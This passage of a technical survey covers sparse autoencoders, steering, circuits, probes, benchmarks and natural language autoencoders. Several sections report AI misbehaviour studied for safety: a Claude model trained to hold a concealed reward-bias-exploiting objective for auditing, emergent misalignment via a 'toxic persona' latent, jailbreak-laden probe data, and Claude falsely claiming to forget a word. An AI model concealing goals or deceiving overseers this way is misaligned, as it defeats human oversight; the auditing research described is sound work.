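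Even a dose of 10 times the latent's maximum can add a vector longer than the original activation vector. If activation vectors typically have length 64 and the latent's maximum is 8, this dose adds a vector of length 80. It is therefore best to start within the latent's natural range, increase the dose in steps, and record both the intended effect and the quality of the text at each step.

These controls help to rule out other explanations for a steering effect:

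| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| A random direction of the same length | Any push this large has the effect |
| An unrelated latent at a matched dose | Steering with any latent has the effect |
| Doses within the natural range | The effect appears only at strengths the model never produces |
| Unrelated prompts and standard tasks | The intervention damages the model generally |
| Raters who don't know which latent was changed | The rater sees what the description suggests |

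Even a well-controlled steering success doesn't prove that the model normally uses the latent. Suppose the latent's direction overlaps by 0.2 with another direction, which the model uses to write about bridges. At natural strengths, the latent contributes little along the bridge direction. At 10 times its maximum, it contributes twice that maximum along the bridge direction, and the model may start writing about bridges. As with the sentiment neuron, ablation on ordinary text is better evidence of normal use.

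### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether SAEs would work on a large commercial model. They trained three on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, using ReLU and an L1 penalty. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token.

| Latents | Dead at the end of training |
|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% |
| 4,194,304 | 35% |
| 33,554,432 | 65% |

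The best-known latent, from the largest dictionary, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, with weaker ones on other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues gave the model the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, this latent had the highest average activation of any latent.

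To measure specificity, they had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of this latent and three others on a scale from 0 (the description is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the activating text). Strong activations received high ratings for all four latents, and weaker activations received lower ones. The researchers had chosen these latents because they were easy to describe. They had no rigorous measure of sensitivity, meaning how reliably a latent fires on text that fits its description, and the Wikipedia sentences were only a basic check of it.

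Clamping the bridge latent to 10 times its maximum activation made Claude begin to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, but other latents are better tests of a description. One fired on errors in computer code but not on a spelling mistake in English prose. Clamping it to 3 times its maximum made Claude invent an error message for correct code. When a program contained a misspelled variable, clamping the latent to −5 times its maximum made Claude give the output the program would have produced without the mistake. Another latent fired on functions that add numbers, and clamping it to 5 times its maximum made Claude answer 3 for a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

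Templeton and colleagues present their steering results as individual examples and don't report how often steering worked. Interesting results usually required pushing a latent beyond its natural range. They suspect this is because related latents normally fire together, and they changed only one.

Another of their experiments shows why steering may not identify the normal cause of a behaviour. When they asked Claude to forget a word, it falsely claimed to have done so. Raising a latent for internal conflict made it reveal the word, but so did raising a latent for openness and honesty. This shows at most that either latent can change Claude's answer, not which of them, if either, influences it when nobody intervenes.

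Templeton and colleagues used ablation to test what latents do in normal use, with a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five latents that most increased the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" responded to Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the prompt asked for his team's biggest rival instead, the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect, as expected. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they picked a favourable example and that other prompts revealed no interesting intermediate steps.

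The strength of a latent's activation was a poor guide to its importance. The California latent was only the 97th most active on the prompt. Across this prompt and another, activation had a correlation of 0.12 with the effect of ablation. A faster estimate, called attribution, had a correlation of about 0.8:

attribution = fᵢ (dᵢ · ∇m)

Here m is the difference in score between the two answers, and ∇m is its gradient with respect to the activation vector. One gradient gives an estimate for every latent, so researchers can use attribution to choose which latents to ablate.

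The dictionaries were far from complete. Claude could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 percent of them. In a dictionary with N live latents, a concept generally needed to appear about once every N tokens to get its own latent, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Templeton and colleagues thought the full set of features might be orders of magnitude larger than the set they had found, and that finding the rest with current methods would take more compute than it took to train Claude.

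The researchers also had no direct measure of whether a dictionary was right, since low error and sparsity are only stand-ins for interpretability. The training data included no conversations in Claude's chat format, and some features may be spread over several layers, which a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer can't fully separate. The dictionaries contained latents for deception and power-seeking, but the researchers warned that a model can represent lying without lying, and that they had not shown any of these latents to be useful for safety.

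### Sparse feature circuits

A circuit is a set of a model's parts that together carry out a task. Marks and colleagues built circuits from the latents of SAEs for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer. They also counted each SAE's reconstruction error as a part, so that a circuit can include what the SAE fails to reconstruct.

They started with pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured m, the model's preference for "are" over "is". A part's indirect effect is the change in m when it takes the value it has on the other input and nothing else is changed directly:

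IE = m(first input, with the part's value from the second) − m(first input)

They estimated these effects from gradients, then kept the parts whose effects exceeded a threshold.

Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour the circuit C accounts for:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

M is the full model, and m(C) is the average result when every part outside the circuit C is set to its average value. For m(∅), every part is set to its average. The formula works like loss recovered, but for one task. Completeness is the same score calculated for the parts outside the circuit, to check whether the circuit has missed anything. Ideally, this score is 0.

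Suppose m is 5 for the full model, 1 when every part is replaced by its average, and 4 when only the circuit is left intact. The circuit's faithfulness is then (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. If the parts outside the circuit give 1.8 on their own, they score 0.2 by the same formula. In a model with two independent routes to the right answer, a circuit containing one route and the parts outside it could both score 1, so high faithfulness alone doesn't show that a circuit is complete.

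Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 parts accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance on four grammar tasks, far fewer than the number of neurons needed. Removing just a few of these parts left the model unable to do the task. But some of the parts were error terms, each a whole vector with no description, and performance collapsed when the residual stream's error terms were removed. The researchers also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onward, because earlier layers mostly handle specific words that might not appear in the test sentences.

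After a phrase such as "The athlete that the managers like", the model has to choose "does" instead of "do". Marks and colleagues found latents that detect whether the subject is singular, others that detect the boundary of the clause about the managers, and others that promote the matching verb form. This account is sensible, but the circuit they annotated, which they kept to 86 parts so that people could inspect them all, had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

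### Removing a gender shortcut

Marks and colleagues also tested whether descriptions are good enough to guide the repair of a classifier. They trained the classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish biographies of professors from those of nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could use gender instead of profession.

They found 67 latents in the classifier's circuit and read the text that activated each one, along with the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, many of them because they concerned gender, and set those to zero. This table gives accuracy in percent on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses:

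| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 latents removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 latents removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The gender column shows how well the classifier's answers predict gender, so 50 percent is ideal. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

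This is better evidence for the descriptions than a steering transcript, because Marks and colleagues used the descriptions to choose which latents to remove and then measured the result on labelled data. As a check, they used the balanced set's labels to find the 55 latents that contributed most to gender accuracy. Removing those gave the same profession accuracy, 88.5 percent, but accuracy for the worst group was only 62.9 percent. The main weakness is that the researchers had designed the task and knew the shortcut was gender. A harder test would have people judge the latents without knowing what the classifier had learned to exploit.

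### What a latent's weights add

Activating examples show where a latent fires but not what happens next. Liu and Deng look for its effects in the weights, without running any text through the model. They calculate four things for each latent:

- **Input tokens:** the dot products of its encoder weights with the model's token embeddings, which indicate the tokens that tend to activate it.
- **Output tokens:** the tokens its direction promotes, which EleutherAI also calculated for the female-pronoun latent.
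- **Queries:** its direction multiplied by the next layer's query weights.
- **Keys:** its direction multiplied by the next layer's key weights.

An attention head compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and takes more information from positions whose keys match the query. A latent can therefore change which positions the head takes information from without promoting any particular word.

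Liu and Deng called a latent semantic if its top tokens were spelled similarly, had similar embeddings and clearly outscored other tokens. By the output-token measure, about a quarter of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 9B met these criteria, averaged over layers. That share depended heavily on the thresholds, ranging from about 50 percent with looser ones to 10 percent with stricter ones. The pattern across layers was more robust. In Gemma 2, semantic latents were most common in the early and late layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, early latents mainly matched input tokens, and late ones mainly promoted output tokens.

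Liu and Deng found that some latents had specialized roles in attention. Removing latents whose queries concentrated on a few keys changed the next layer's attention more than removing comparison latents did, with median ratios between 43 and 2,161. For latents whose keys attracted strong attention, the ratios were between 9 and 37.

For example, a latent might fire at the end of every relative clause. "Ends of relative clauses" would accurately describe what activates it and would score well on detection and fuzzing. But if the latent makes the next layer attend to the subject, that description omits why the latent matters for choosing the verb. In Marks and colleagues' grammar circuit, clause-boundary latents worked in much this way, carrying information about the subject past the clause.

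The weights only approximate how a latent behaves. Liu and Deng examine only the next layer's attention, so they miss effects through MLPs. They simulate attention by comparing every latent with every other, although only a small fraction are active on any real text. Ablation can confirm how a latent's direction affects later layers, but not what its encoder responds to. Testing the encoder's response requires changing the input, for example by adding the tokens that the encoder weights favour and checking whether the latent activates.

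## Comparing dictionaries with simpler methods

Nobody has a list of a language model's real variables to check a dictionary against, but researchers can test whether the dictionary is useful. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that if latents match the concepts a model uses, they should improve performance on a hard task with known answers.

One such task is detecting a labelled concept from a few examples. Training a linear probe on Gemma 2 9B means setting 3,584 weights, one for each coordinate of the activation vector, and with 20 training examples many settings fit equally well. If the dictionary already has a latent for the concept, training only involves selecting that latent and choosing a threshold. This should require fewer examples and be less likely to fit a coincidental pattern in the training data.

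### Probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they picked the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average activation on the last token differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, all trained on the raw activation vectors.

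Reporting whichever method did best on the test data would favour the side with more attempts. The researchers therefore picked the method with the best validation score for each task, then measured its performance on the test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. Including them did not improve average performance with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. Validation scores are misleading when training data is mislabelled or test data is shifted, so in those cases the researchers compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, which did better on average.

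A latent's description can mislead. One latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent doesn't fire on the French phrase.

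Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. It dropped to 8.7 percent when they added a baseline that learns which tokens to focus on. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that this happened repeatedly, with early gains for SAEs disappearing once the researchers found a strong enough baseline. Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

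### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar negative result on a safety task. They trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful requests. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless requests contained harmful text but asked only for something like a word count. The hardest test used new sources of prompts and new jailbreaks.

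They expected a probe on a few latents to do well on the new data, because it would have less room to pick up irrelevant patterns. Instead, an ordinary linear probe did better, scoring 0.999. Single latents couldn't fit even the training data well. Probes on about 20 latents could, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data. Fine-tuning the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap.

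Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstructions lost information. When the test data resembled the training data, a linear probe trained on the reconstructions did only 0.002 worse than one trained on the original vectors, but on the new data it did 0.048 worse. The reconstruction error evidently contained information that helped the probe generalise.

The rest is harder to explain. "Harmful intent" may be a mixture of many concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no single latent for it. The dictionary may also have missed the right concepts or learned them badly. Smith and colleagues suspect a combination of these, and they also came to doubt whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on this task.

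Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority, partly because of this experiment. Other groups had also found SAEs weaker than simple methods for steering models and removing knowledge from them, and the few successes involved narrow tasks. The team still recommends SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour and finding faults in datasets. Using their own SAE's latents, they had discovered that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded by looking for question marks. They fixed this before training the linear probe, so some of the probe's success is due to the SAE.

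### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting a concept and steering a model towards it. They took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 chat models. GPT-4o-mini wrote text containing each concept, and near misses that used a related word in another sense.

The simplest competitor was the difference-in-means vector:

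w = (average x with the concept) − (average x without it)

The dot product of the activations with w detects the concept, and adding a multiple of w to the activations steers the model towards it. Computing w took 144 labelled examples per concept.

For steering, a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. These are averages over the four layers:

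| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

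An answer with no zeros scores at least 1, so the SAE's average of 0.165 means that at least 83 percent of its steered answers received a zero on one or more ratings.

The two SAE rows suggest that bad descriptions caused most of the detection problem. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the latent, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words did about as well, so detection is not a demanding test of whether a latent captures a concept. Choosing latents with labelled examples didn't improve steering. Similarly, the linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst steering methods.

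Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrates SAEs. They matched latents to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept only latents that scored well on a measure of their effect on the output. They then tuned the steering strength for each of the 50 best matches. These latents came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but prompting still did better. Testing only the best matches shows what a well-chosen latent can do, but not how often a dictionary has one for a given concept. Jørgensen and Hansen also consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. This objection matters for judging SAEs as science, but less for choosing a practical way to steer a model.

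### SAEBench and its audit

These comparisons set SAEs against other methods. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compared SAEs with one another, using eight measures on more than 200 dictionaries:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether reconstructions preserve the model's predictions |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a written description predicts when a latent fires |
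| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents can detect a labelled concept |
| Absorption | Whether first-letter latents miss words they should cover |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can move Paris to Japan and leave its language French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but not of other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier using a shortcut, such as gender |
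| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing the latents for one class leaves other classes alone |

Better reconstruction did not reliably improve the other scores. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but at typical L0 values they did best on five of the eight measures. Widening the dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered and the description scores, but for most designs it worsened absorption and the removal of spurious correlations.

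Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting contributes to the decline. If 50 narrower latents replace one "professor" latent, removing 20 of them leaves most of the concept in place. Removing more latents did not eliminate the decline, so absorption may also contribute.

Some of the measures are unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six tests from the suite, which by then included a version of sparse probing with Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds to see how much the scores varied by chance. For single-latent probing, the scores of two SAEs had to differ by 0.035 on the original five datasets for the difference to be reliable, but by only 0.004 on the 113 datasets. For targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents removed, they had to differ by 0.083, nearly as much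 as the average score of 0.094.

Targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal had more serious problems than noise. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as SAEs trained, as if training had made the dictionaries worse. On artificial data, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on the spurious correlation test. Chanin recommends dropping both tests.

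This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since these are two of the five measures on which they led. It may also help explain why changing the level weights in a Matryoshka SAE improved one of these scores and worsened the other. Small improvements in design remain very hard to detect. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished four similar Matryoshka variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

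### Tests with known features

The most direct test uses data whose features are assumed to be known. In 2024 some of the SAEBench researchers evaluated SAEs on models trained on chess and Othello moves, with labels taken from the state of the board. These labels may not match the model's features, because a model can encode the board in other terms, as the Othello model described earlier did.

Artificial activations avoid this problem. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate activation vectors as sparse sums of known directions, with correlations and hierarchies between the features. SAEs trained on these vectors show several faults also seen in SAEs trained on language models, including weak probing results and good reconstruction despite poor latents. Every feature in this data has a direction, so these faults can arise even when the linear representation hypothesis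 is true. Smith and colleagues' result is therefore only weak evidence that their model has no direction for harmful intent.

A dictionary can be useful even if it is inaccurate. Chanin trained 35 SAEs, each with 4,096 latents, on vectors built from 16,384 features, then matched the learned directions to the true ones. The average cosine similarity for each SAE was between 0.56 and 0.79. Yet for almost all of these SAEs, a probe on 16 latents detected single common features with more than 99 percent accuracy. In another artificial test, Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs recovered only 9 percent of the true features.

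### Finding concepts nobody labelled

Defenders of dictionaries reply that these comparisons don't test the main reason to use one, which is that it can help researchers find concepts nobody had thought of. A probe requires someone to name a concept and label examples of it first.

Emergent misalignment supports this argument. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In 2025 OpenAI researchers looked for latents that became more active after such fine-tuning. One of them, which they called a "toxic persona" latent, fired in ordinary text on the words of morally dubious characters. Raising it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and lowering it in the fine-tuned model reduced them. A probe probably would not have suggested a persona as the cause. However, once researchers have both aligned and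 misaligned answers, they can compute a difference-in-means vector without a dictionary.

Crosscoders can compare two models directly, but an L1 penalty can make a concept that both models share look new in the chat model. If the concept is somewhat weaker in the base model, the penalty may shrink its direction there to zero, so the latent appears to exist only in the chat model. In 2025, Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues found many such false differences between Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. A BatchTopK crosscoder was less prone to this problem and found chat-specific latents for refusals and personal questions.

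Simpler methods can lead to discoveries too. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE latent to notice that AI-written texts in one dataset usually ended with a full stop, while human texts more often ended with a space. Their ordinary classifier also pointed to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text. But they ran it after they had learned from the latent what to look for, so this doesn't show that they would have found the fault without the SAE.

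### An audit with a planted objective

Anthropic researchers created a stricter test of discovery by training a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden objective. They first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. Finding the odd behaviours is not enough for an auditor to succeed, because the auditor must also identify the objective that explains them.

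In an earlier experiment, AI agents succeeded at this audit with an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other text. The first SAE may have mainly helped the agents search the training data. A dictionary can find concepts that nobody labelled, but only if they appear often enough in the text it was trained on.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the audit with a new tool that replaces the dictionary with written text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation vector x and writes a text t. The reconstructor reads only t and tries to recover x. Training reduces

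L = ‖x − R(t)‖²

where R(t) is the reconstructor's output. Both models start as copies of the one under study and first learn from summaries written by Claude. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for texts that lead to accurate reconstructions. The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditing agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) but no access to the model's training data found the model's hidden objective in 12 to 15 percent of attempts. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The experiment's sparse autoencoder (SAE), trained on general text, had latents for individual quirks such as chocolate in recipes but not for the idea of reward-model bias.

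The NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on the invented documents. That is fair, since an auditor at the company that built a model could also start from a copy. The choice of layer is a more serious concern, because the researchers placed the NLA where earlier work had already found a latent for reward-model bias. NLAs at a later layer produced text about specific biases but not about reward models. Even at the chosen layer, more than four in five audits failed.

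### What the text can and cannot be trusted for

NLA explanations often contain invented details. For a two-line poem about a carrot and a rabbit, one explanation quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims remained common throughout training. General themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Readers can check a quotation against the prompt, but they can't check a claim about the model's reasoning that way.

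Other evidence can sometimes confirm an explanation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian. Its NLA explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect the training data. They found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

SAE latents can help check an NLA's text. In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. Tracing the computation through SAE latents supported this, because latents for "ends with 91" were already active while the model read the problem.

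Compute requirements also limit NLAs. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on 16 high-end GPUs, and explaining each activation vector takes about 500 tokens. Latents and linear probes need far less compute to run on every token. Anthropic has also continued to work on SAEs, and its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) presents a new variety.

### Choosing a tool

| Task | First choice | Reason or precaution |
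|---|---|---|
| Detect a concept with labelled examples | Linear probe | Usually more accurate than latents, and cheap enough to run on every token |
| Detect a concept from a description alone | Prompted language model | Descriptions often point to the wrong latent |
| Make a model write about a topic | Prompt | Outperformed every steering method in AxBench |
| Steer without changing the prompt | Direction trained on labelled examples | A latent can also work if its effect on the output is tested first |
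| Look for unexpected patterns in a dataset | Dictionary | Read the latents that differ most between classes, then check the data |
| Find what fine-tuning changed | Dictionary or BatchTopK crosscoder | Confirm candidates by steering and ablation |
| Remove a shortcut without labels for it | Dictionary | Test the repaired classifier on balanced data |
| Trace the steps of a computation | Dictionary, preferably of transcoder latents | Include the reconstruction error |
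| Get first ideas about a strange answer | NLA if one exists, otherwise a dictionary | Confirm the idea with a different method |

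## Choosing between a language model's own neurons and learned latents

An MLP layer's own neurons are a dictionary that needs no training. Interest in using them faded after 2023, when a human rater could make no sense of the typical neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model. Later comparisons also favoured learned latents. Several studies from 2026 have reopened the question of which dictionary is better, using newer models and a different way of reading the neurons.

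### What a gated neuron computes

In the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of its input x, the gate g = w_gate · x and the up-projection u = w_up · x. It then multiplies them:

a = σ(g) u

σ is a smooth function similar to ReLU, usually SiLU or GELU. σ(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is well below zero. The neuron adds a fixed vector, w_down, scaled by a, to the residual stream.

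A ReLU neuron can't go below zero, but a gated neuron can, because u can have either sign:

| g | u | a (with SiLU) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

An activation can be strong only when the gate is positive, but it can then be either positive or negative. A positive activation adds w_down and a negative one subtracts it, so the two have opposite effects on the model. They also have different causes. For example, if w_gate is (1, 0) and w_up is (0, 1), the input (3, 2) gives an activation of 5.7 and the input (3, −2) gives −5.7.

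Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski work out the general case in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. For a large positive gate, the gradient of the activation is

∇a ≈ u w_gate + g w_up

When g and u are similar in size, the positive end of the neuron responds most to inputs along w_gate + w_up, and the negative end to inputs along w_gate − w_up. These two directions are perpendicular if w_gate and w_up are equally long and perpendicular to each other, which is roughly true of the surveyed models. In Gemma 3 4B, the strong activations of 300 sampled neurons roughly followed this pattern.

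It therefore makes sense to give each neuron two dictionary entries, one per sign, as Choi and colleagues did with their "West Coast" and "East Coast" neuron. A layer of 10,240 neurons then has 20,480 entries. A failure to split neurons by sign can't explain the poor results of 2023, though, because Bricken and colleagues' model used plain ReLU neurons, whose outputs are never negative.

It also matters where one reads the neurons. The last step of an MLP, the down-projection, turns the neurons' values into the vector added to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, it turns 14,336 neuron values into 4,096 output coordinates, each a weighted sum of all the neuron values. Like the coordinates of the residual stream, these are not a privileged basis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research on circuits used these output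 coordinates as the neuron baseline. Some of the apparent advantage of latents therefore came from comparing them with these coordinates instead of the neurons themselves.

### Circuits built from neurons

Arora and colleagues repeated Marks and colleagues' subject-verb agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 others to evaluate it. They ranked the units by estimated effect, kept the top ones, and measured each circuit's faithfulness and completeness.

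Circuits built from the neurons before the down-projection were about 100 times smaller than those built from the MLP outputs after it, but still slightly larger than those built from SAE latents. The remaining gap closed when the researchers changed how they estimated each unit's effect.

Their first method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs' activations, and needed ten backward passes through the model. The replacement, RelP, needs one. It holds certain factors fixed at their current values, including the attention pattern and the scaling in each normalisation step, so that the rest of the calculation is linear. A neuron's score is then

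score = (a on the first input − a on the second) × ∂m/∂a

where m is the model's preference for the right verb.

RelP halves the gradients at the product inside a gated neuron, because otherwise the output would be counted twice. If the two factors are 3 and 2, the product is 6, but multiplying each factor by its own gradient gives 6 for each, or 12 in total. Halving the gradients gives each factor 3. Shortcuts like this affect only the ranking, because Arora and colleagues measured the finished circuits on the unmodified model.

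With RelP, about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting a neuron once for each token position where it matters. SAEs on the MLP outputs, eight times as wide as the vectors they reconstruct, did about equally well, but they needed training, and their circuits could include the reconstruction error as an extra, unlabelled part.

The test is fairly easy to pass because agreement is a simple task and the sentences follow templates. The researchers also left attention working when they ablated neurons, so the 200 neurons don't explain how information about the subject reaches the verb. The connections are also hard to interpret because there are so many of them. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the circuit needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 percent faithfulness.

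A second experiment used 50 questions about state capitals, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. For the Dallas question, the method found 257 important neurons in the chat version of the model. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic researchers had used cross-layer transcoders to find the same six groups in a different model. Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

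The researchers chose those 23 by hand, which leaves 234 important neurons out of the explanation. The best single result depends less on that choice. Changing one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions.

### Latents that copy neurons

If neurons and latents give similar circuits, they may be picking out the same things. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked this by comparing the weights of 13 public transcoders with those of the neurons they imitate. They count a latent as a copy of a neuron if its encoder weights and direction both closely match that neuron's, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7.

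Copies are a minority of the latents but fire far more often than the rest. These figures come from two-thirds of the way through each model:

| Language model | Copies as a share of latents | Copies as a share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.0% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.2% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.0% | 38.0% |

The share of activations made up by copies is close to zero in early layers, and it also depends on training. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, copies made up 64 percent of activations in Google's transcoder, but 13 to 25 percent in the TopK transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained.

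A latent that copies a neuron is usually narrower than the neuron. At the same layer, the typical copy fired about a third as often, on a subset of the same text.

The copies are also the latents that survive retraining. Shabalin and Piotrowski applied Paulo and Belrose's two-seed test to transcoders of several sizes:

| Latents in the transcoder | Recur across seeds | Copy a neuron | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
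| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

More than 90 percent of the neuron copies recur in both the smallest and largest transcoders. Among the other latents, about 9 percent recur in the smallest and 1 percent in the largest. But at a million latents, about 11,500 of these other latents recur, which is just over half of all those that do, so the paper's summary that only neuron copies are stable is too strong. Nobody has yet worked out what these 11,500 latents are.

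Many of the remaining latents in the TopK transcoders had hardly moved from their random starting weights, which would explain why they differ between runs. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most live latents had moved a long way, whether or not they were copies. Either way, the starting weights have a strong influence. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoder weights at neuron directions, the share of latents with a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11 to 92 percent. The transcoder also reached the same loss sooner, so quite different sets of directions can evidently work equally well by that measure.

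### Pruned neurons as a replacement for the layer

An MLP can serve as its own sparse dictionary if one keeps only the strongest neuron activations at each token, typically 32 to 128 per layer, and sets the others to zero. On Gemma 3 4B, without adjustment, the pruned output is less accurate than always predicting the average.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained one matrix per layer to correct the pruned output. Across the models they tested, this correction brought predictions closer to the original model's (a lower KL divergence) than transcoders did, although the pruned neurons still explained less of the variance. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's behaviour.

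That is plausible, but the comparison was uneven. The training objective for the correction matrix included the KL divergence itself, and the public transcoders were not tuned for it. Giving each transcoder the same matrix would show how much of the advantage comes from the neurons.

Neurons are easier to interpret when they fire strongly. In a sort test, where a judge matches passages to units, neurons did about as well as latents when the passages came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. This helps explain why Paulo and colleagues, whose tests sampled from every tenth of the range, found that latents had much better descriptions.

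Across Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 classification tasks, the best single neuron had a higher average AUC than the best single latent in all eight models (0.81 to 0.86, against 0.76 to 0.85). The gap was only 0.011 on Llama 3.1 8B.

### Rare phrases and mixed colours

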